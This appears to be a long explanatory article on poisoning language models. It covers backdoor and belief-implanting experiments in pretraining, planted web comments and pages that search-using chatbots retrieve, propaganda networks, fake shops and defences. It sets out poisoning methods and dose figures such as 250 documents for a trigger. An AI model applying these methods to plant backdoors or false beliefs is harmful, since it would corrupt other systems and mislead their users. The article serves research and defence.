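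The 0.13% estimate may be too high. In a separate sample, only about 23% of the pages with comment sections accepted posts from people without an account. Counting only those pages would reduce the estimate to about 0.03%, and spam protection that doesn't show in a saved page could reduce it further. However, 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, and filters discard most of those, so pages with planted comments could make up a larger share of what is left. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Wikipedia's is a share of the finished corpus. The estimate also covers only comments, and a propaganda network can publish its own pages. Since several corpora draw on Common Crawl, a planted page could enter more than one of them.

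The planted comments did not seem to affect whether pages passed the filters. Of the pages with planted comments, 5.5% passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the team did not consider significant. Having a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve the pass rate. Most pages failed for reasons that had little to do with the comment. One page passed the quality filter with a score about 300 times the threshold, although its planted comment denied a basic fact of physics.

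### Gibberish after a trigger

Researchers test how much planted text it takes to change a model by adding the text to the training corpus themselves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such pretraining experiment so far. The researchers planted a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

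The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of size and data. For each combination, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data and trained three models with each number, 72 in all.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the share of planted text, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents. It depended on the number of documents instead, so a larger corpus gave no extra protection. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from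 fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of planted text. They found a similar pattern when they planted examples in a later training stage, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The experiment showed that 250 planted web pages can make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, but it didn't test whether they can make a model believe something false. A false belief is probably harder to plant. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so nothing else in the corpus trains the model to respond to it differently. A false opening date for the Brooklyn Bridge would be contradicted by every page that gives the right one, and a larger corpus would contain more of those pages. A false date for a small town's bridge would be more like the trigger, because hardly any text would contradict it.

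The figure of 250 also doesn't apply directly to comments. Graf and colleagues use it to estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages. But the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 38 words has roughly 50, so 250 comments would contain about a thirtieth as much planted text.

### Preferences and false facts

Belief manipulation is poisoning that aims to change a model's answer for everyone who asks, without a trigger. The planted text favours a claim or a product. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested it on models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. In the planted conversations, an assistant always preferred the same product in each of 50 pairs and gave the wrong answer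 to 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer.

After the models had gone through post-training, which included no planted text, the researchers asked new questions about the same comparisons and checked whether each model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. The poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter model generated the claim that Texas was slightly smaller than California, with false areas for both.

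In this experiment, a 0.1% share meant planting 100 million tokens, an average of a million for each comparison. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller shares only for a gibberish backdoor, which survived post-training at 0.001%. They argued that an attacker could reach 0.1% by altering encyclopaedia text alone, since it made up 4.3% of the original OLMo corpus. In Olmo 3's mix, encyclopaedia text is only about 0.04%, so even altering all of it would not reach 0.1%.

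Graf and colleagues repeated the test with three of the product comparisons and smaller models. They trained each model on roughly 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share of planted text meant more planted tokens for a larger model. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the poisoned models preferred the planted brand than clean models of the same size did. The token counts are approximate.

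| Model size | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

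Before post-training, the shift depended more on the amount of planted text than on its share. About 2.6 million planted tokens moved the smallest model by 18.6 points, and a similar amount moved a model eleven times larger by 17.6 points, although the share was one-tenth as large. This resembles the result for gibberish, but three product comparisons are not much evidence. It may also matter that people disagree about which car brand is better, since a corpus would more consistently contradict a false claim about the length of a river.

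Post-training removed more of the effect in the larger models. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest about 14%. When the planted text had no question and answer labels, the largest model kept none of the shift. The remaining shifts in the larger models may be partly noise, because each comparison had only 20 test questions and the largest model shifted slightly more at 0.01% than at 0.1%.

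Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and belief manipulation, so it is too early to conclude that large models are safe. Little of the effect lasted in Graf and colleagues' largest model, but a lack of planted text can't explain this, because the model was trained on about 52 million tokens about a single comparison. The two teams used different post-training data, and Zhang and colleagues trained each model on only 5% of the tokens in a full OLMo run. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

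Medical falsehoods are a more worrying case than car brands. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, an open corpus, with medical misinformation. According to a summary by NYU Langone Health, where some of the team work, this significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores might not notice the problem. Alber and colleagues' supplementary material shows that the names of specific medicines are among the rarest medical terms in the corpus, so it probably contains less text contradicting a lie about an unusual medicine than one about high blood pressure.

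### Damage to general quality

Planted text can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same size and training length, using perplexity on clean text. If ε is the planted share of the training data, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately

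Δ(ε) ≈ C · ε^a

where C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Both changed with the size of the model and the length of training, and a was usually not a whole number.

This was unexpected, because a simple argument predicts that the exponent a should be 2. A small amount of planted text moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε. Clean training has already minimised the loss, so the slope there is zero and a small move raises the loss in proportion to the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues proved that a fractional exponent requires something less smooth than this argument assumes. They then built a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information and a cap τ limits how much any one example can count.

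A low cap throws away what the rare examples could teach, while a high one gives planted examples more influence. With plenty of data, the cap causes an error of order τ^−(q−1) and the planted text an error of order ετ. The number q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer. The loss depends on the square of the total error, and the best cap makes the two parts about equal:

τ^−(q−1) = ετ, so τ = ε^(−1/q)

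The extra loss is then proportional to ε^(2−2/q). When data are scarce compared with the number of parameters, a single planted example can outweigh the few genuine ones that affect the same parameter. The extra loss then scales as τ^−q + ετ², which is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)) at the best cap τ.

If q is 2, the exponent is 1 with ample data and 0.5 with scarce data. Removing 99% of the planted text would then reduce the damage a hundredfold with ample data but only tenfold with scarce data. By the simple argument, the reduction would be ten-thousandfold.

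Halder and colleagues proved these results only for the simplified model. They hypothesize that the length of training plays the role of the cap in a real language model. In their experiments, planted text made up a larger share of the training data than in most studies of backdoors, and they did not measure whether a model treated any false claim as true. The trade-off is still relevant to facts, because a training method that limits the influence of unusual text would also make it harder for a model to learn a date that only one accurate page records.

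### How firmly a model holds a false fact

A model that gives a planted answer might only be repeating a phrase. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could learn a false fact more deeply than that. The researchers further trained a post-trained Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters on 40,000 model-written documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that all took one false claim for granted. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this separately for each of 24 claims, which ranged from plausible to absurd.

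The researchers tested whether a model would apply a false claim as well as repeat it by setting tasks that depended on the claim indirectly. For example, a model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for an oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. The models generally used the false claims, though less reliably when the claims were absurd.

The researchers then tested whether the models would keep their false beliefs when challenged. They told the models that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that contained the false claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. Most of the false beliefs survived these challenges, and some models tried to persuade their opponent. Beliefs in absurd claims were less stable.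 A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this rule in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

In a separate test on six false claims, giving the reasoning model Qwen3-32B more time to reason had almost no effect on its answers. The researchers varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it mostly repeated itself. In one example, its reasoning mentioned that recipes commonly use 350°F, but it still answered 450°F. The researchers suspect that current training doesn't reward models for questioning firmly held beliefs. The models also had only their own memory to rely on and couldn't test the claims.

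Slocum and colleagues fitted probes to the trained model's activations using ordinary general-knowledge questions, then applied them to the implanted claims. Except for the most absurd claims, the probes mostly classified the false version as true and the correct version as false. Since the facts had not changed, this is what one would expect if a truth direction represents what the training text asserts.

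In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that could separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and included 20 more topics that they had not trained it on. They then fitted a probe to 59 of the 60 topics at a time and tested it on the one left out.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the strict probe detect it? |
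|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Yes |

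Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style. But the pattern fits the idea that a model can resist a falsehood that conflicts with much else it has learned.

Slocum and colleagues' method is much stronger than anything a commenter could do. They controlled the training, used tens of thousands of documents on a single claim, and did no further post-training that might have weakened the effect. The effect stayed the same or grew in larger models, so size alone does not protect a model. The post-training that followed the planted text may therefore explain why the effect was weaker in Graf and colleagues' larger models.

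Telling a model a false fact in its instructions had a shallower effect than training it on documents that stated the fact. The model often acted on the claim but gave it up under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to accept facts supplied in its instructions. This training strengthened the effect, but the model still gave up these beliefs more easily in a long argument than beliefs it had learned from documents.

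### Defences in the training pipeline

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups existing defences into those that look for planted text before training, those that limit its influence during training, and those that test the finished model. Many of these defences target backdoors, but a plausible false sentence is harder to find than a strange backdoor trigger. Zhang and colleagues expect fluent English text containing a false claim to get past most filters, because those filters screen for things like leftover page code and toxic language.

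Graf and colleagues propose filters that consider where text comes from. Extraction software could remove reader comments or judge them separately from the article. Developers could give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and compare successive snapshots of a page to flag new comments. Website owners could also require accounts, limit how often people post and moderate what appears. But removing all comments would also remove useful corrections. If a retired engineer had corrected the blog's date in a comment, the filtered page would contain only the wrong date.

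Rewriting works well against some kinds of planted text and badly against others. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite web pages passage by passage in the style of Wikipedia, then checked what remained of the planted text.

| Planted material | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|
| Claim that one product is better than another | 65.3% |
| Trigger meant to unlock harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
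| Instructions repeated after a trigger | 1.0% |

A rewriting model preserves meaning and discards odd strings, so it removes most of the text a backdoor depends on. It keeps about two-thirds of the biased claims, which it was not instructed to check.

Further training on clean text can weaken planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues tested this with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after a trigger. The switching faded slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps, and how fast it faded depended on how they had mixed the planted examples into the earlier data. For a false fact, the result probably depends on whether the clean text mentions the subject, because even a trillion more tokens of recipes and football reports would not correct the bridge's opening date.

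Developers can also check a model's answers against a trusted source to catch both planted and accidental errors. Alber and colleagues compared medical answers with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which medicine treats which disease. According to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a news report on the study, the method could catch about 90% of the harmful content. The database also relies on published research, but someone posting a comment online can't change it. It covers only the relationships that experts have entered, and few subjects have databases as thorough as those in medicine.

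### What remains untested on frontier models

It is uncertain how far these results apply to the most capable commercial models. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens. Even the smaller Olmo 3 model learned from about 23 times as much text. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and the belief experiments that trained models from scratch used at most 7 billion parameters. None of these studies followed a false claim from a public web page through filtering, full-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning to a frontier model's answers.

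Developers could test this without misleading anyone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they include harmless backdoors at different rates in a large training run and check which ones remain at the end. Developers could test beliefs the same way, using invented facts about a fictional town. If some of the facts contradicted the rest of the corpus and others concerned things that no other page mentioned, the test would also show whether it takes more planted documents to instill a belief when more text contradicts it.

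## Planted pages in the search results that chatbots read

The hotel owner who wants the bridge to seem older could wait a year or more for planted comments to pass through crawling, filtering and training, and they might still have no effect. With a chatbot that searches the web, the owner only needs a page that the search engine will rank highly, and can check daily whether it has changed the chatbot's answer.

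### From the question to the citation

Chatbots differ in the details, but a web search usually involves five steps:

1. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine looks these up in its index, a stored catalogue of pages, and ranks the pages that match.
3. The system copies passages from the highest-ranked pages into the model's input, along with the question.
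4. The model writes an answer using these passages and what it learned in training.
5. The system adds links to some of the pages as citations.

The search can carry over a user's mistake. If someone wrongly believes this is the oldest bridge in the county and asks why, the system may search for "oldest bridge in the county", and the hotel's page will match well.

In the second step, many systems represent the query and each passage as lists of numbers, q and d, and compare them using cosine similarity:

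cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A value near 1 means that the two texts are about similar things, not that the passage is right. "The bridge opened in 1911" and "The bridge opened in 1921" would score almost the same for a question about the opening date. Wei Zou and colleagues showed in 2024 that this kind of matching gives little protection. When they added five texts for each target question to a database of millions, the models gave the wrong answer the team had chosen about 90% of the time. Web search engines are harder to manipulate because they also use signs of a site's reputation, such as links from other sites.

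Reputation matters less when there is little to choose from. Suppose n honest pages and m planted pages answer a question, and the search engine can't tell them apart. On average, planted pages then make up this share of what the model reads:

m / (m + n)

If every page contributes equally, a single planted page supplies all of the text when there are no honest pages, but only 1% when there are 99, and the publisher would then have to plant 99 pages to supply half. A good ranking system would lower the planted share on a well-covered subject, but it can't promote a better page if none exists. Search engine researchers call this a data void, where so little reliable text answers a question that whatever anyone has published dominates the results.

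The citations in the last step help less than one might expect. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers.

### Invented facts that nobody had denied

The hot-dog test of February 2026 took place in a data void. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a page on his own little-visited website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never happened. He told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating his ranking within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that the subject was easy to dominate because hardly anyone had ever searched for it.

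Germain also invented some traffic police officers who were famous for hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them during the conversation, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, described two of them as real people.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title by publishing a page about a later contest that she had supposedly won, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named him as champion. He suspects that his BBC article helped, because it repeated the claim in order to expose it, and other blogs had also picked up the claim. If he is right, debunking a false claim can strengthen it in the search results. This would fit Schuster and colleagues' results on repetition, but one failed attempt is not much evidence.

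The researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström ran a medical version of the test by inventing a disease called "bixonimania". Scientific American's *The fake disease that fooled AI* describes how readily chatbots absorbed it and repeated it to users. An invented name is useful because every later mention must trace back to the planted text. Asking the same chatbot with search switched off would show whether it had learned the name in training or was looking it up. But an invented name also guarantees a data void, so the result doesn't show whether a planted page would change a chatbot's answer about diabetes.

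This can happen without anyone targeting chatbots. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes finishing an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, then thinking he had missed something major after running into a loop of unreliable AI search answers and a fictional website belonging to a real company. The company supposedly stored oil around the world, but its listed phone numbers matched a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and a gynaecology practice. The company was registered, so checking its registration would have been misleading. The phone numbers were a better test because they connected the website's claims to something outside it.

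### Two audits of the Pravda network

Propagandists have a strong motive to plant pages for chatbots to read. Publishing large amounts of text so that chatbots will learn or retrieve it has become known as LLM grooming. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, brought the issue to wide attention in March 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that a network of websites called Pravda, Russian for "truth", was deliberately getting false claims into the data that chatbots retrieve. The network had 150 domains and had published about 3.6 million articles, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

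Some news coverage, such as Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), described the audit as evidence about training, although Sadeghi and Blachez wrote about retrieved data. The difference matters because a company can remove a website from its search index in a day, while a claim absorbed in training may stay until the next model.

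Alyukov and colleagues, at universities in Britain and Switzerland, ran their own audit in April 2025 and got a much lower figure.

| | NewsGuard audit | University audit |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false claims, each in three wordings | 13 questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Style of question | Neutral, leading, or from someone trying to spread the claim | Neutral, asking for yes or no and a list of sources |
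| Repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Cited a Pravda site | Seven chatbots did so at least once | 8.2% of answers |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?", according to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. He had not banned Donald Trump's social network, but a chatbot designed to be helpful may look for a reason. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, which makes "no" an easy answer. When asked to help spread a claim, a model can write the text without treating the claim as true. NewsGuard averaged all three wordings, so a chatbot that always repeated claims when asked to spread them, and never otherwise, would score 33%. The average therefore doesn't measure how often a curious user would be misled.

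The choice of claims explains less. Three of the 13 questions in the university audit concerned stories that major news organisations had widely debunked, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. If we leave those out and assume that every false answer came from the other ten, the rate rises only to 6.6%. Developers may also have fixed some answers before the audit, since five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, which had been public for almost seven weeks.

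Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts or its scoring rules, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. The last criticism seems to conflict with the breakdown in The Decoder, which separately lists answers that debunked the claim (48.2%), were inconclusive (18.2%) or repeated it (33.5%). But without the scoring rules, nobody outside NewsGuard can check how it sorted the answers. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it released the audit alongside a new service to protect language models from foreign influence operations.

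### Is a data void an alternative to grooming?

Alyukov and colleagues think that data voids explain their results better than grooming does. They sorted their questions by how well other sources covered the subject:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Detailed claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

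These citations appeared only where reliable coverage was thin. If grooming had worked, the researchers argue, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions. Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, four used it to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 cautioned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation. The rest presented the site as one side of conflicting reports, which gives it more credit than it deserves.

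The argument against grooming seems too strong. By the formula above, flooding the web has little effect on answers about a subject with thousands of honest pages, but it can decide the answer on a neglected one. Successful grooming would therefore also show up mainly in obscure questions. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates pro-Kremlin stories in bulk whether or not Western media have covered them, so it doesn't appear to be targeting gaps. But anyone who publishes 3.6 million articles will fill many gaps without targeting them. A Pravda page could reach the top of the results because the network had published it where there was a data void.

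The evidence of intent is stronger. NewsGuard cites a January 2025 talk in which John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, spoke to Russian officials about pushing Russian narratives into AI. The talk doesn't show that the effort worked, though, and Alyukov and colleagues warn that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

Neither explanation accounts for another pattern in their data. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never cited a Pravda site. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda citations. Gemini may have drawn on other websites that carried the same stories, learned the stories in training, or guessed.

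Alyukov and colleagues consider guessing unlikely because they saw no made-up web addresses and because several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions. The second reason is weak, since chatbots that guess on a yes-or-no question will often agree by chance. Guessing could also explain why Gemini gave inconsistent answers to the same question 17% of the time on average, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots. The 416 answers come from only 13 questions, so one or two unusual questions could change the totals greatly.

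The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, counted how often chatbots cited outlets that the Russian state runs, controls or is linked to, such as RT and Sputnik. It used new accounts and connections from Spain, France, Germany and Italy. Loaded questions produced more of these citations. The Insider reports that ChatGPT cited such sources nearly three times as often for the most manipulative wordings as for neutral ones. Across the chatbots, the share reached 28.5% for questions about Ukrainian conscription and perceptions of NATO, and was 10% or less for war crimes and refugees.

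These percentages support the view that a question's wording and subject affect which sources a chatbot finds, which is a reason to distrust any single percentage for "how often chatbots repeat propaganda". They don't measure false answers, because citing RT to show what the Russian government claims is not an error.

None of the three audits can show how much difference the propaganda made, because none compared the chatbots' answers with answers produced without it. A company that runs a chatbot could make that comparison by asking the same questions with the 150 Pravda domains removed from the search results. Any false answers that remained must have come from somewhere else. The findings may also be out of date, because all three audits tested chatbots from 2025 and search results change daily.

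### Sellers and scammers

Germain tried his hot-dog test after Lily Ray, a search consultant, told him that companies were already influencing chatbots in the same way to promote their products. He mentions a study in which about 44% of searches for the best product of some kind led ChatGPT to cite a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first. He also found reviews of a medical product that relied on a fake study posted by a company. On a page of search results, the reader can see that the company wrote the review, but an answer that summarises the review may omit this. Germain says that people also click on the links less than they used to.

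Criminals can also fake an entire shop. TechSpot's *PSA* reports that ChatGPT's shopping results included clones of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The clones took customers' money and card details and delivered nothing. Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January 2026 and been absorbed by its new owner, Next, so people were searching for an official website that no longer existed. But Dunelm still had a website, so a data void, or lack of genuine results, can't be the whole explanation.

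Anna Jones of Ask Silver, the scam-checking service that found the clones, suggested that someone might have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had removed the sites from its search index, which points to search results rather than training as the source. If the model had learned the addresses in training, removing them from the index might not have been enough.

In the largest test of this problem, in September 2026, the brand-protection company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity where to buy the products of 151 brands. Origo's *Veszélyes webáruházakat ajánlhat a ChatGPT, a Gemini és a Perplexity* (2026) reports that 15% of Perplexity's answers contained at least one risky web address, compared with 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of these answers, 57% recommended the risky address as a place to buy, 34% mentioned it without a warning and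 9% warned the user. Risky addresses came up about twice as often for smaller brands, which presumably have fewer genuine pages about them, as for larger ones.

Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns* puts the overall share at nearly 9% of 6,795 answers. Together with the 57%, this means that about one answer in twenty recommended a risky address. Of the 718 addresses that Podqi flagged as risky, 351 were fraudulent and 367 were inactive. An inactive address can't be used to steal card details, although a scammer could register it later.

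CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* puts the figure at more than 18% for the same research, perhaps because that figure includes websites that infringed a brand's rights, or that a chatbot consulted without naming. Podqi sells protection against fake shops, so it benefits from defining them broadly.

Questions about shopping in a particular country produced the worst results, with 16% of answers containing a risky address. Some chatbots listed regional stores for brands that had no official website in the country. Such questions create a data void because no correct address exists. CBS News gave the example of a fake shop whose address combined "us" with the name of the streetwear brand Stussy. Perplexity described it as the official site and recommended it for authentic goods.

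A model can also produce a wrong address without reading a planted page. *Holiday Shopping on ChatGPT Raises Scam Concerns* (Captain, 2025) describes a test in which the security company Netcraft asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family for the login pages of 50 brands. Of the 97 domains the models gave, 33 did not belong to the brand. Five of these belonged to unrelated companies, and the other 28 were unregistered or inactive. Netcraft may have tested the models without web search. It found no active scam among the 33 domains, but a scammer who learns which unregistered address a model tends to give can register it and wait for customers.

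Scammers also plant false customer-service numbers. The security company Aurascape reported in December 2025 that Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews had given users fraudulent numbers for airlines. A false number may be harder to spot than a false web address, because the digits don't show who will answer. Aurascape sells protection, and a few confirmed examples don't show how common the problem is.

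### Website owners who feed crawlers nonsense

Some people plant bad text to protest against AI companies copying their work without permission, or to slow the development of AI. Nepenthes, a free program released in January 2025, leads crawlers into an endless maze of generated pages, which it can fill with nonsense. The organisers of Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, ask website owners to feed AI crawlers corrupted material, including computer code with subtle errors.

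These projects target training data more than search results, and it is unclear whether either has changed a deployed model. Ordinary quality filters would probably remove much of the nonsense. Subtly wrong code is more likely to get through, but developers can test code by running it. An activist who wanted a model to repeat a particular false claim would face the same difficulties as the hotel owner.

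If careful publishers protest by blocking crawlers or filling their sites with decoys, while propagandists let every crawler in, chatbots will have fewer good pages to read. The publishers may have every right to do this, but it would reduce n in the formula above.

A website owner who tries this on a search engine also risks being flagged for spam. Google's spam policies forbid cloaking, which means showing search engines and human visitors different content to manipulate rankings and mislead users. A protester may have no interest in rankings, but an automated system might not distinguish the protest from cloaking.

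### Ranking and lists of bad sources

Google responded to the BBC's findings in May 2026 by explicitly including attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search in its definition of search spam. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* says the policy covers both the summaries above the results and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced, according to Ticong (2026) in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*.

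If so, the change may make little practical difference. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* notes that Google has tended to introduce rules before it could detect violations on a large scale. 24 Канал's *AI-чатботы легко обмануть*, a Ukrainian news report, says that researchers carried out similar manipulations with other invented facts after the change, but the account is second-hand and gives no details of the test.

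Some older rules look at least as useful. Google's ban on "scaled content abuse" covers copying other sites' feeds and automatically translating them to produce many pages of little value, much as Alyukov and colleagues describe the Pravda network doing. Another rule covers buying expired domains to exploit their reputation, and Podqi found re-registered domains among the risky addresses in its shopping test.

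All of these rules concern how and why someone published a page. They don't require the page to be accurate, so the local history blog's honest mistake about the bridge is not spam. That is probably a sensible limit, since few people would want a search company to rule on every disputed fact, but it means the rules don't keep the mistake out of search results.

A search company can also exclude known bad sources. This would work well against 150 identified domains, at least until the network registered new ones. Republishing is harder to stop. The Insider reports that ChatGPT, in three languages, cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reprinted, and that Grok cited posts by RT propagandists on X. Blocking listed domains would miss both unless the company also traced where the text first appeared. Lists are also less useful against fake shops, because a scammer can build a new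 one in minutes and needs it to last for only a few sales.

### Warnings, abstention and better pages

If a bad page still reaches the model, the chatbot can warn the user. ChatGPT did this most often in Podqi's test, but in only 24% of its answers that contained a risky address. Google responded that Gemini provides links so that people can check its answers. Links may help someone check a historical date, but a link to a fake shop takes the customer to the scam's own pages, which are designed to look genuine.

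Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines show a banner when a query falls into a data void and pass the warning on to any chatbot that uses the results. Google already shows such banners, though inconsistently. This seems more promising than having a model judge each page by its style, because the search engine has data on how many sites cover a subject. Telling whether those sites are independent is still difficult, since the blog and the hotel would look like two sources for 1911.

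The chatbot could also decline to answer when it finds only one weak source. Ahdritz and Kleiman's fan fiction test suggests that instructions alone may not be enough to produce this behaviour, so developers would have to train it carefully.

Refusing to answer from a single page also withholds correct answers. If 90% of such answers were correct, a chatbot that refused to give any of them would withhold nine right answers for every wrong one it avoided. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true of a web address where someone will enter a card number, but it is unlikely to be true of a bridge's opening date. For the bridge, a chatbot could instead give the date and add that it comes from one local blog, so that the user knows how little evidence supports it.

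The remaining option is to publish better pages. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that search engines work with news organisations to fill data voids before someone else does. They also recommend that governments and donors support journalism and research on neglected subjects. But nobody can anticipate every question, and a debunking that repeats the false claim may promote it, as perhaps happened with the hot-dog contest.

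But filling a single gap can take little work. Next could keep a page at Russell & Bromley's old web address that tells customers where to find the brand's shoes. If the county archive put the bridge's opening date of 1921 online, a chatbot that searched for the bridge would at least find a disagreement it could report.

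## How one source can affect many systems at once

A page from the county archive could correct every chatbot that searches for the bridge, but a mistaken page can also mislead them all in the same way. If ten chatbots give the date as 1911, their answers may all come from one blog, so their agreement may be weaker confirmation than it seems.

### Why errors coincide

Developers often start from the same data. Graf and colleagues reported that several open corpora draw almost entirely on Common Crawl. The training data of commercial models has overlapped too. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) compared developers' disclosures and found that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi models were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, and that GPT, Llama and PaLM were also trained on Wikipedia and collections of books. Developers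 have generally disclosed less since 2023, so it is hard to say how much the training data of current models overlaps.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten systems has a 5% chance of absorbing a false claim. The probability that all ten absorb it is 0.05¹⁰ if the chances are independent, but 5% if all ten depend entirely on one source. In an intermediate case, the claim has a 10% chance of entering a shared corpus, and each system that uses the corpus then has a 50% chance of absorbing it.

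| Invented case | At least one system absorbs the claim | All ten absorb it | A second system has it, if the first does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |
| Partly shared | 10% | About 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| One shared source | 5% | 5% | 100% |

The expected number of misled systems is 0.5 in every row. Sharing a source therefore makes systems more likely to err together, but it doesn't make errors more common. A publisher's attempt to mislead them fails more often, but misleads more systems when it works. A user who checks one chatbot against another also learns less from their agreement. Real systems probably resemble the middle row, because developers filter the same crawl in different ways.

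### Models that learn from each other

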